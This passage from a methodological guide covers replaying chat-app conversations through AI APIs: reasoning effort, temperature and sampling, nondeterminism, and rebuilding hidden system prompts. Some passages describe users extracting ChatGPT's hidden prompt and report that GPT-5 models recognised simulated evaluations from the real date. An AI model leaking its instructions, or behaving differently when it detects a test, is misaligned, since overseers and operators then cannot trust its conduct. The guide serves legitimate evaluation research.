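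The team concludes that these settings cannot account for the gap between apps and APIs. The evidence supports this for the levels and benchmarks the team tested, but they did not directly compare reasoning off with reasoning on. The "off" column suggests that this change often matters more than the choice of level. With reasoning on, GPT 5.4 gained about seven points on HellaSwag, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gained about four on BBQ and lost about four on HellaSwag. These differences are approximate because they come from separate batches of runs. In another batch without reasoning, GPT 5.4 scored only 81.7% on HellaSwag.

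Haiku's results also show why one test isn't enough to choose a reasoning level. In the app, Haiku scored 89.2% on HellaSwag, close to its API score with the largest reasoning budget. That result alone would suggest that the app had reasoning on. But the app scored 84.0% on BBQ, well below every API setting in the table, and turning reasoning on moves the API score further from the app's. None of the tested settings reproduces both app scores.

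The study lists a thinking level for Gemini but no effort level for GPT 5.4. GPT 5.4's main API scores, 94.6% on HellaSwag and 92.8% on BBQ, are closest to its results at high effort. If the app ran at lower effort, that mismatch could have produced part of the reported gap.

The team also did not vary effort on the benchmarks with the largest gaps, WinoGrande for GPT 5.4 and the sycophancy test for Haiku. It changed one setting at a time, so the results cannot show how effort and a system message interact.

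### Effects on judgments

Reasoning made a much larger difference when Scarso and colleagues asked Grok to rate their pseudo-scientific claim about ancestry and migration from 0 to 100. They tested two models through the API, each with and without reasoning, in two rounds three months apart. These are the average ratings:

| Model | November 2025, no reasoning | November 2025, reasoning | February 2026, no reasoning | February 2026, reasoning |
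|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 50.5 | 75.0 | 48.8 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.0 | 54.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 |

The rating fell by 14 to 27 points in all four comparisons. It also became less predictable. In February, Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 without reasoning and 10.9 with it, even though the team used temperature 0 for both. A replay with reasoning on may therefore need many more runs than one without it.

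The study used a single claim, and it lists the reasoning and non-reasoning variants as separate model versions. These variants may differ in more than the amount of reasoning, so effort may not explain the whole drop.

The type of question probably explains some of the contrast with the benchmark results. A multiple-choice question has one right answer, and if the model already picks it almost every time, more reasoning can hardly improve the score. Scoring answers only as right or wrong also hides changes in tone, length and caution. A rating of a loaded claim has more room to change. The model may respond to the claim's scientific vocabulary when it doesn't reason, whereas reasoning may show that the conclusion does not follow from the science. How much that lowers the rating can vary from run to run.

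Conversations about health, delusions or a personal conflict are usually more like the rating task than a school science question, so a researcher replaying them should not assume from the benchmark results that effort makes little difference.

### Finding the closest level

If the app's label does not settle the level, the researcher can compare the API's levels with saved app answers:

1. Find out what the app's label meant on the date of the conversation. Note the plan and device, and check whether the user changed the setting partway through.
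2. List every level the API model accepts, including "none" or "minimal" where available. Some models cannot run without reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, rejects requests that turn thinking off.
3. Set the level explicitly in every request and leave plenty of room for output. The API's output limit includes reasoning tokens, so a low limit can stop the model before it writes any visible answer. OpenAI suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.
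4. Run the same prompts several times at each level, on the same day and in mixed order. Save the number of reasoning tokens where the API reports it. If two levels use about the same number on these prompts, the choice between them probably matters little.
5. Compare the content of the answers first, especially whether they show the behaviour under study. Then compare their length and delay.
6. Choose the closest level using some of the saved conversations, and check it on the others.

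Reply length is a useful clue to reasoning effort only on some models. Anthropic says effort barely changes reply length on Claude Fable 5.2, so two replies of equal length from that model may have been produced at different effort levels.

Response time is even weaker evidence of reasoning effort, because it also depends on server load, network speed and tool calls. A company can also speed up a model without changing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2. Since April 2026, ChatGPT has had a Fast answers feature, which replies more quickly to common factual questions when it has a high-confidence answer ready. These replies might look like low-effort output from a model, so it makes sense to turn the feature off in the personalization settings before a timing test.

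Response time can still help identify the effort level when the difference between the app and the API is large and consistent. If the app takes a minute for each of twenty short answers and the API takes two seconds at low effort, low is probably the wrong level. A difference of a few seconds on one answer is very weak evidence of a mismatch.

Often, several levels will fit about equally well. Suppose that a harmful reply appears in 4% of API runs at low effort, 6% at medium and 11% at high, and that the saved app conversations resemble both medium and high. The researcher should then report a rate of 6% to 11% and give the result for each level. (These figures are invented.)

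If the app produces the harmful reply in 20% of runs, none of the three levels matches it. If there were enough runs to rule out chance, something other than the choice among these levels must also differ between the app and the API, such as the system message or the model version. The researcher should still report all three results, which range from 4% to 11%.

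## Matching temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature, top-p and a few related settings control how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. They barely affect scores on multiple-choice tests, but they can change how often an unusual reply appears. Programmers can no longer change these settings on many newer models, so replays on those models must use the company's defaults.

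### Temperature

The model gives each candidate token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, then:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here exp(*x*) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*, and the sum runs over all the candidates.

Suppose there are only three candidates, A, B and C, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of A is 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. Other temperatures give these results (rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100%):

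| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 18% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises A's probability by less than a third but cuts C's to about a sixth of its previous value. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

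### Top-p and related settings

Top-p removes unlikely tokens before the software picks one. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.9, A and B together reach 91%, so the software drops C and rescales A and B to 73% and 27%. At a top-p of 0.95, A and B fall short of the threshold, so C stays and the probabilities don't change. At 0.5, only A is left.

The two settings interact. At temperature 0.5, A and B together reach 98%, so if the software applies temperature first, a top-p of 0.95 now removes C. AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, advises programmers to change temperature or top-p but not both. It also describes top-k, which keeps only the *k* most likely tokens.

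OpenAI also has frequency penalty and presence penalty settings for some models. Both make repetition less likely by lowering the scores of tokens that have already appeared in the text.

### How one token can change an answer

In the three-token example, two runs pick the same token 51% of the time at temperature 1 and 77% of the time at 0.5. If an answer contained five such choices, two runs would agree on all five 3% of the time at temperature 1 and 26% at 0.5. Most tokens in real text are far more predictable than this, but a long answer has many places where several words would fit.

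Each token also becomes part of the input for the next one, so a one-word difference near the start of a reply can produce a different kind of answer. For example, if a user asks whether their neighbours are spying on them, a reply that starts with "Yes" will probably go on to support the idea. One that starts with "Probably" could still go either way, and one that starts with "I" may go on to express concern.

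### What is known about the apps' settings

People have been guessing at ChatGPT's temperature for years. In *ChatGPT and API results are quite different*, a 2023 discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer asked why GPT-3.5 answered differently in ChatGPT than through the API at temperature 0. Someone replied that ChatGPT's temperature was probably around 0.7 but gave no evidence. Even if the guess was right, it was about a model that is now several generations old.

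Using the API's default is a better starting point, but the app may use a different one. OpenAI's *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* warns that the Playground, a website where programmers try out prompts, may use different defaults from the API. If two of OpenAI's tools for programmers can have different defaults, ChatGPT's defaults can also differ from the API's.

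The Claude app probably runs six older models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, at the default temperature, top-p and top-k, though Anthropic doesn't say so directly. According to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic watermarks text from both the app and the API with a statistical pattern that software can detect but readers can't. On these six models, the watermark may be unreliable when any of those settings has a non-default value, so using such values in the app could undermine the watermark in Anthropic's own product.

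The watermark is another reason to leave the defaults alone. Raschka explains in *claude text watermarking* that a secret key and the preceding tokens determine which candidates the software slightly favours. On the six older models, changing the temperature may therefore also turn this preference off. Anthropic says the watermark doesn't affect the text's meaning or quality, so the effect on a replay is probably small.

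### API defaults and restrictions

Claude's API has a default temperature of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, according to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for Ruby programmers. A companion page, Anthropic's *Class*, says that models released after Claude Opus 4.6 do not support top-p or top-k. Anthropic's guides for individual models add restrictions on temperature:

| Model | Can a programmer change the sampling settings? |
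|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | No; Anthropic tells programmers to leave the settings out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | No; any non-default value returns an error |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Setting them can return an error |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, but not temperature and top-p together |

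The Fable entry comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the Opus entry from its *migration guide* for Opus 5, and the Haiku entry from its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). OpenAI's sample response shows 1 for both temperature and top-p. On Amazon's service, Claude's default top-p is 0.999, which removes only the least likely tokens.

Fewer models are available for temperature experiments. For example, Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 to leave its API on 30 November 2026. If a model rejects temperature changes, the replay has to use the default. The app may use another value, since a company doesn't have to follow the limits it sets for customers.

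Some software changes or drops a setting without returning an error, so a researcher may not notice. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Sonnet 5. Someone who compared several temperatures for this model through OpenRouter would see no effect and might wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter.

A similar fault affected Agno, a library for building AI agents. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) explains that the library treated a temperature of 0 as if the programmer had left the field empty, so Claude ran at its default, near 1. Agno announced the fix in May 2026, so earlier studies that used it and reported a temperature of 0 for Claude may have run at the opposite end of the scale.

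### Why temperature 0 is a poor default

Researchers often set the temperature to 0 to make their results repeatable, and OpenAI recommends it for that purpose. This is useful for finding a bug in a program, but a replay is meant to show what the app's users would see. Scarso and colleagues' app ratings showed that users see varied answers.

Temperature 0 can also badly distort the rate of a behaviour. Suppose that a reply turns harmful if the software picks one particular token over the only alternative, and that this happens 60% of the time in the app. At temperature 0, the software would always pick the likelier token, so the replay would show harm in every run. If the app's rate were 40%, the replay would show no harm at all. (These figures are invented.)

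Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Anthropic warns that results will not be fully deterministic even at 0. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes responses at this setting as mostly deterministic, with a small amount of variation still possible.

### Why answers still vary at temperature 0

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation to rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a computer may calculate (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

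Many programmers blame the way graphics chips split a calculation among parts that finish in an unpredictable order. He argues that this isn't the cause, because the calculations that language models use to generate text avoid that problem. As a demonstration, he multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got exactly the same result each time. The variation comes instead from how servers group requests:

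1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
2. The software divides up its additions differently for different batch sizes, to keep the chip working efficiently.
3. The new order changes the rounding, which slightly changes the scores of the candidate tokens.
4. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can put the other one first. The answer then continues from a different word.

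A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get two answers because other people's requests arrived at the same time.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with publicly available weights, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave "New York City".

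He then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers came out identical, which is strong evidence that he had found the cause. But the fix slows the model down. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix, compared with 26 seconds without it.

The figure of 80 answers comes from one prompt on one model, so it is weak evidence of how much ChatGPT or Claude would vary. Researchers who run a model on their own hardware can use the fix, but customers of a commercial API can't, because they don't control how its servers add numbers.

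### Sampling settings and test scores

Wang and colleagues tested whether sampling settings could explain the gap between apps and APIs. They used the same four models and two benchmarks as in their tests of reasoning effort, but turned reasoning off. They tried three temperatures and two values of top-p, changing one setting at a time and leaving the other at the provider's default. The table gives the average percentage score over three runs, with ranges calculated from unrounded scores.

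| Model | Benchmark | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.5 | Temp. 0.7 | Top-p 0.9 | Top-p 0.95 | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | HellaSwag | 87.1 | 86.7 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 85.5 | 1.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | BBQ | 90.8 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | HellaSwag | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | BBQ | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 94.0 | 0.3 |
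| Claude Haiku 4.5 | HellaSwag | 92.0 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.0 | 91.9 | 0.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | BBQ | 88.0 | 87.7 | 88.2 | 87.8 | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | HellaSwag | 95.9 | 96.7 | 96.3 | 96.7 | 97.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | BBQ | 95.0 | 95.7 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |

None of the eight comparisons showed a statistically significant difference (the lowest p-value was 0.30). The largest range, 1.6 points, is about one and a half questions out of 93. The gap between app and API for these models and benchmarks averaged 2.4 points, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 on BBQ it was 4.6. Sampling settings, within the values the team tried, are a poor explanation for gaps of that size.

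The settings had a small effect on consistency. Test-retest agreement was lower at temperature 0.7 than at 0 in all eight rows, by about one percentage point on average. Even at temperature 0, only GPT 5.4 on HellaSwag was perfectly consistent.

The team did not test temperatures above the default or vary the temperature with reasoning enabled. Reasoning could make temperature matter more, because temperature also affects the sampling of the hidden reasoning tokens, and different reasoning can lead to a different answer.

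### Open-ended text and rare behaviours

Multiple-choice tests are poor at detecting the effects of temperature because the answer is a single letter, and a capable model usually gives the right letter a much higher score than the others. If the right letter leads its only rival by 8 points, the software picks the wrong one about 3 times in 10,000 at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature can't improve the result by more than that. Temperature has more effect on a long reply about someone's health or marriage, which has no single right answer and many words that could easily have been different.

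Accuracy also doesn't measure variety. A model could get the same score by giving one explanation 100 times or 100 different explanations, as long as they all ended in the right letter. A researcher may want to measure that variety, for example to test whether an app recommends the same few companies to everyone.

Rare behaviours are especially sensitive. Suppose that a reply becomes dangerous only if the software picks a token whose score is 4 points below that of the only alternative. (This example is invented.) In 1,000 replies, the expected number of dangerous ones depends heavily on the temperature:

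| Temperature | Chance per reply | Expected in 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 18 |
| 1.2 | 3.4% | 34 |

A researcher who believed the forum guess and set the temperature to 0.7 would find three dangerous replies where an app running at 1 would produce 18. A benchmark score could be almost the same at both temperatures.

### Finding settings that fit

1. **Start with the provider's defaults.** Set them explicitly if the model accepts the fields, as OpenAI advises, and leave them out if it doesn't. Save the full request and any settings that the API returns.
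2. **Check that the temperature setting works.** Ask for the opening sentence of a story 20 times at temperature 0 and 20 times at 1. If the answers are equally varied, some software on the way to the model may be dropping the setting.
3. **Draw many samples from both sides.** Send the same prompt to the app and the API repeatedly, in new chats and on the same day. One app reply shows that an answer is possible but not how common it is.
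4. **Vary the temperature where the model allows it.** Values such as 0.5, 0.7 and 1 are enough to show whether it matters for this prompt. Leave top-p at its default.
5. **Compare the distributions.** Sort the replies into categories, such as refusing, warning and complying, and compare the share in each. Then compare how much the replies vary in length and wording.

Total variation distance is a simple measure for the last step. Take the difference between the app's share and the API's share in each category, ignore the minus signs, add the differences up and halve the total. The result is 0% if the shares are identical and 100% if the two sides have no category in common. Here is an invented example:

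| Source | Refuses | Warns | Complies | Distance from the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 20% | 50% | 30% | |
| API, temperature 1 | 15% | 55% | 30% | 5% |
| API, temperature 0.5 | 5% | 75% | 20% | 25% |
| API, temperature 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Temperature 1 fits best here, even though the most common reply at every temperature is a warning. With only a few samples, a gap of 5% could easily be due to chance. The section "Testing and reporting a replay" explains how many samples are enough.

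When reasoning is off, one-word answers allow a stricter check. If the app usually answers "yes" and the API usually answers "no", over enough runs to rule out chance, then temperature and top-p are not the cause, for the same reason that temperature could not explain the gap in Grok's ratings.

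## Rebuilding the system message

A researcher can add the app's system message to an API request, but the available text may be unofficial or incomplete, and the API may not accept it in the role the company uses. When Wang and colleagues tried this with five systems, the average API score moved close to the apps' average, but scores on individual benchmarks were no closer to the apps' scores overall.

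### From messages to tokens

The chat template joins the messages in a request into one token sequence and marks where each one begins. OpenAI has published a template called harmony for gpt-oss, its family of models with publicly available weights. The egg question from the first section would produce roughly this sequence:

1. A marker that opens a message, the word "system" and a marker that opens the text. The text identifies the model as ChatGPT and gives its knowledge cutoff (the date when its training data ends), today's date and the reasoning effort. Another marker closes the message.
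2. The same opening markers with the word "developer", then the programmer's instruction to answer briefly and plainly.
3. The same markers with the word "user", then the question about the egg.
4. An opening marker and the word "assistant", with nothing after them. The model's output begins here.

Tool definitions are part of the sequence too. *Harmony Format Enables Structured gpt-oss Outputs* reproduces an example in which the developer message defines two functions, one for finding the user's location and one for checking the weather. Adding a tool or changing the reasoning effort therefore changes the text that a gpt-oss model reads, even if the programmer's instructions stay the same.

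### How the roles rank

OpenAI trained gpt-oss to prioritize some roles over others when instructions conflict. *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese translation of OpenAI's guide to the harmony format, lists the roles from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user, assistant and tool. What most programmers call the "system prompt" goes in the developer message, which ranks second.

The names are confusing because OpenAI has changed them. The first edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how its models should behave, used "platform" for messages that OpenAI adds and "developer" for the role formerly called "system". A later edition, quoted in the forum thread *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?*, put system messages at the platform level. Neither developers nor users can override rules at that level (OpenAI, 2025). By March 2026, OpenAI's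 *Our approach to the Model Spec* was calling such rules "root" or "system" instructions.

Suppose that a request contains the instruction "Reply in one sentence" and the user then asks for a full page about eggs. The instruction has the same wording in every role, but the ranking gives it a different weight:

| Role of the instruction | Who writes this role in OpenAI's API | Likely reply under the ranking |
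|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI | One sentence |
| Developer | The programmer | One sentence |
| User | The programmer, usually passing on the user's words | A full page, because the later request has equal rank |

Real models follow the ranking imperfectly. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested this by giving five models an essay task with a block of up to 160 rules. The block went either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message, with the system prompt left empty. With 160 rules, moving the block to the user's message had these effects:

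| Model | Change in the share of rules followed (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No clear difference |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini Flash | −8.7 |

Moving the rules mattered more than changing their format in four of the five models. The rules did not conflict with the user's request, so the study measured how well models follow instructions in each position, not which one they follow when instructions conflict. It still shows that the same text can have a different effect in another role, and that whether the move helps or hurts depends on the model.

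*A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) also moved instructions from the system message to the user message, and found that a model's ability to follow precise instructions in one position did not directly carry over to the other. A researcher who pastes an app's system message into the user's turn may therefore get a different result from one who puts it in the developer role. Lipphardt and colleagues' comparison had a similar mismatch.

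Position within a message can also matter. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) fine-tuned a model to treat system text as instructions, then inserted irrelevant text before the key instruction. The model no longer reliably distinguished the roles. The same text placed after the instruction did much less harm. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, which have had much more training, but it is a good reason to keep a rebuilt prompt in its original order.

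### Lines that OpenAI adds to API requests

OpenAI can also add its own text to an API request. The easiest way to detect this is to ask for today's date with tools turned off, because a model can't determine the date unless its input includes it.

Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date in a bare API request and got the correct answer. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the correct date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one.

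OpenAI has confirmed some of these additions:

| Model | Added information | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Knowledge cutoff | A forum reply on behalf of OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | Current date | Willison's test |
| GPT-5 | Knowledge cutoff, advice on formatting, level of detail | Text extracted by users |
| GPT-5.2 | Advice on formatting, tone and emojis; level of detail | Text extracted by a forum user |
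| GPT-5.5 | Current date in UTC | OpenAI's guide for programmers |

The GPT-4o mini reply in *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* explained that the model made more mistakes about recent events without the added sentence. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises programmers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has it. OpenAI's guide for GPT-6 does not mention an added date, so anyone using those models should repeat Willison's test.

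The extracted lines could affect a replay more than the date does. The version in *TO OPENAI*, an August 2025 complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes GPT-5 as an assistant accessed through an API and discourages Markdown and tables unless the user asks for them. If a researcher adds ChatGPT's prompt below those lines, the model receives two descriptions of where it is running, and the API description has higher priority.

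*OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes such a conflict. A programmer used the system prompt to tell four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave that date. GPT-5 mini gave the real date, 12 February, and its response cited a conflict between a developer instruction and the system message. The programmer's "system prompt" had evidently reached the model as a developer message. This was one informal test, but it shows that a researcher replaying an old conversation can't assume the model will use a date set in the prompt.

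Evaluators at Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in simulations, had the same problem. In *What would be the best solution for you?*, they reported that GPT-5 models could recognize that they were in a simulation because they knew the real date. According to a reply in *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*, OpenAI's API team mostly supported letting programmers override the date but had other priorities.

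The extracted GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 prompts also set the default level of detail to 3 on a scale from 1 (minimal) to 10 (very detailed). This setting may be connected to `text.verbosity`, an API field with the values low, medium and high. If a replay matches the app's content but not its length, changing this field is worth trying before rewriting the prompt.

### Published and extracted prompts

Researchers can start from official text for Claude, because Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat app. Willison (2026) notes that the archive goes back to July 2024. He turned it into dated files that make it easy to see changes, such as those between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. xAI has also published prompts for Grok on GitHub since May 2025.

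Most of the ChatGPT system prompts in circulation come from users who got the model to repeat its hidden text. This can work, but the model may skip, paraphrase or invent parts. Willison could not confirm the GPT-5 API prompt that another user, Tommy Hughes, had extracted. He thought it was probably accurate, partly because similar text had leaked before. In a reply to him, GPT-5 also rated its level of detail at about 3 out of 10, the same number as in the prompt.

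Two August 2025 extractions from the GPT-5 API show how parts of a prompt can go missing. Hughes's copy, as Willison quotes it, stops halfway through the sentence about code or an app displaying the output. The forum copy continues past that point with the advice on formatting, but it lacks the lines about the level of detail that appear in Hughes's. A researcher using only one of them would have had an incomplete prompt.

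Getting the same text several times in separate chats is better evidence than a single extraction. It still doesn't prove that the text is complete, because the model could leave out the same part every time.

Even an exact copy of the main prompt may lack other text that the app sends:

| Missing part | Why it matters | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Current date | It affects answers about age, deadlines and recent events | Use the date of the original reply, then check that the model accepts it |
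| Tool definitions | The prompt may mention a search tool that the request does not include | Declare an equivalent tool or remove the text about it |
| User's settings | A chosen personality or custom instructions can change the tone and content | Ask the user for them, or use conversations where they were off |
| Text added mid-conversation | The app may insert a reminder or warning after certain messages | Look for sudden changes in the replies, and report the possibility |

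DEJAN's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of ChatGPT's prompt from 7 August 2025, includes several of these variables: that day's date, a "Personality: v2" setting, and instructions to be warm and gently humorous. Someone who reused the text unchanged in December would have sent the wrong date and perhaps the wrong personality instructions.

The knowledge cutoff in the ChatGPT prompt is June 2024, while the cutoff in the extracted API prompt is October 2024. If both copies are accurate, ChatGPT and the API probably use different GPT-5 models. Copying the cutoff from one prompt to the other would then give the model the wrong date.

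### Five systems with a rebuilt prompt

Wang and colleagues tested how much a rebuilt prompt helps. They found publicly circulated prompts for five of their seven systems, added them to the API requests and reran all nine benchmarks, giving 45 system-benchmark pairs. They warn that the prompts may have been incomplete or out of date.

Adding a prompt made the API less consistent. Test-retest agreement fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the apps' 94.8%. The remaining 0.6-point difference was not statistically significant, but the data are also compatible with a difference of about 1.5 points. As with the apps, lower accuracy could explain part of the fall.

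Adding the prompt barely changed the accuracy gap between the app and the API. According to the paper, the average absolute gap went from 6.5 points without the prompt to 6.4 with it (p = 0.94 for the change). With the prompt, the gap was still significant in 22 of the 45 pairings.

In the paper's results table, the 45 gaps instead average 3.8 points without a prompt and 4.2 with one. The team may have measured the gap question by question, which would give larger figures because gains on some questions would no longer cancel losses on others. Neither calculation shows a meaningful improvement.

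However, the average scores moved towards the apps'. The table below gives each system's average over the nine benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results, and its average absolute gap from the app.

| System | API (%) | API with prompt (%) | App (%) | Gap without prompt (points) | Gap with prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 86.0 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 89.7 | 86.8 | 84.7 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
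| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 87.9 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 91.0 | 85.3 | 86.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| All five | 89.0 | 86.0 | 85.6 | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The prompts removed about 3 points of the 3.4-point difference between the API and app averages, but much of that reduction came from opposite errors canceling out. GPT 5.3 Instant and Gemini fell below their apps' averages, while the other three systems stayed above theirs.

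The prompt brought the API closer to the app in 28 pairings and moved it further away in 17. Gemini improved most. On specialist facts, for example, its gap shrank from 9.8 points to 2.2. The average gap rose because of one extreme result, GPT 5.3 Instant on HellaSwag. Without it, the average would have fallen from 3.9 to 3.6 points.

A rebuilt prompt can therefore help, but researchers can't assume that it will, even if the average score looks right.

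### Two cases where the match got worse

GPT 5.3 Instant scored 88.3% on HellaSwag through the bare API and 91.3% in the app. With the circulated prompt, its API score fell to 63.0%, widening the gap with the app from about 3 points to 28.

On the sycophancy test, adding the system prompt moved Claude Opus 4.6's API results further from its app results. The model passed 68.1% of the pairs in the app and 79.2% through the bare API, so a good replay should have made it more sycophantic. With the prompt, it passed 88.0%, which widened the gap from 11 points to about 20.

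Chance is a poor explanation for either result, since both p-values for the gap between the app and the prompted API round to zero. But the scoring could have contributed. The team excluded responses when its software could not extract an answer, and it does not report how often this happened in the prompted runs.

Exclusions could easily explain the Opus result. The software looked for a verdict only in the first 150 characters of a reply. If the prompt made Opus begin with sympathy or background, the software would have missed some verdicts. Excluding ten of the 100 pairs would raise the score from 79.2% to 88.0% if Opus would have failed all ten.

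Exclusions are much less likely to explain the HellaSwag result. GPT 5.3 Instant got about 82 of the 93 questions right without the prompt. For exclusions alone to lower its score to 63%, the software would have had to drop about 63 of those correct answers and none of the 11 wrong ones. The model probably chose many more wrong endings, or the software misread its choices.

A missing instruction is another possible cause. Each HellaSwag question consists of ten completed scenarios followed by a new one with four possible endings. In the main runs, the team began each question with a request for a single letter. These runs replaced earlier ones that lacked the request. The paper describes the request as uniform across access conditions but does not give the dates of the prompted runs or their exact input. If some of the prompted runs lacked the request, GPT 5.3 may have misunderstood the task.

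Extra text can affect answers in this way. *Don't Tell AI What Time It Is* reports that adding a timestamp lowered measured accuracy by about 10%. This was mostly because the model put extra words around a correct answer and the scoring software rejected it. Wang and colleagues' software was better at finding an answer in a longer reply, so this problem should have affected their results less.

Long prompts can also lower scores directly. *Using GPT-5.6* reports that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in OpenAI's own tests of coding agents. But the ChatGPT app has a system prompt too, and GPT 5.3 still scored 91.3% there. Length can explain the HellaSwag drop only if the circulated prompt was much longer than the real one, or if something else in the app offset the effect of its prompt's length.

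Several other explanations fit both cases:

- The circulated text may have belonged to another date or model version. The alias that the team used for GPT 5.3 Instant also moved to a new version on 16 March 2026, during the study.
- The prompt may have described tools that the API request did not include.
- The team may have sent the text in a different role from the one the app uses. The paper does not say which role it chose.
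- The app and the API may have used different model weights.

The published data can't separate these explanations. It is also unclear whether the prompt's instructions mattered or whether any long text would have had the same effect, because the study did not test an unrelated prompt of similar length.

### Rebuilding and testing a prompt

1. **Find the text for the right model and date.** For Claude, use Anthropic's archive. For ChatGPT, collect several extractions from the same week and compare them. A prompt from even two weeks earlier may be wrong, as it would have been for GPT-5.2 Instant when OpenAI changed its personality in January 2026.
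2. **Fill in the variables.** Add the original date, the user's personality setting and any custom instructions that were active. Check that the knowledge cutoff belongs to the model in the replay.
3. **Match the tools.** If the original conversation had search available, declare a search tool. If tools were off, delete the passages about them. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting instructions can make GPT-6 Astra pause or stop early, so leftover text may do more harm on newer models.
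4. **Use the highest role available.** In OpenAI's Responses API, put the text in `instructions`, keep its original order and leave the user's message unchanged. This is still one level below OpenAI's own messages.
5. **Check for conflicts.** Ask the model for the date in a separate test request. If it gives today's date instead of the one in the prompt, remove date-dependent questions from the comparison or report the mismatch.
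6. **Run the replay with and without the prompt.** Use the same model, settings and day for both. Add a third version with an unrelated prompt of about the same length, such as neutral instructions on spelling and punctuation.

Here is an invented example of what the third version adds. Suppose that the app includes a safety warning in 60% of its replies:

| API request | Replies with a warning |
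|---|---|
| No prompt | 35% |
| Unrelated prompt | 37% |
| Rebuilt prompt | 58% |

With enough runs to rule out chance, this would be good evidence that the rebuilt prompt's content causes most of the extra warnings. If the unrelated prompt had also given 58%, the researcher would have no reason to think the rebuilt text was accurate.

If the rebuilt prompt makes the match worse, the researcher can remove one part at a time, starting with the passages about tools, and rerun the same questions. Trying many versions will eventually produce a close match by luck, so the researcher needs to test the final choice on saved conversations that were not used to select it. If no version matches those conversations better than a request with no system message, that request is the better replay, even though the app certainly has a system message.

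## Rebuilding the conversation the model saw

An app can show the user every message in a conversation while sending the model only some of them. A replay built from the full transcript then gives the API model information that the app's model lacked. This mismatch is most likely in long conversations, but files, edited messages and missing reasoning can also cause it in short ones.

### Making a long conversation fit

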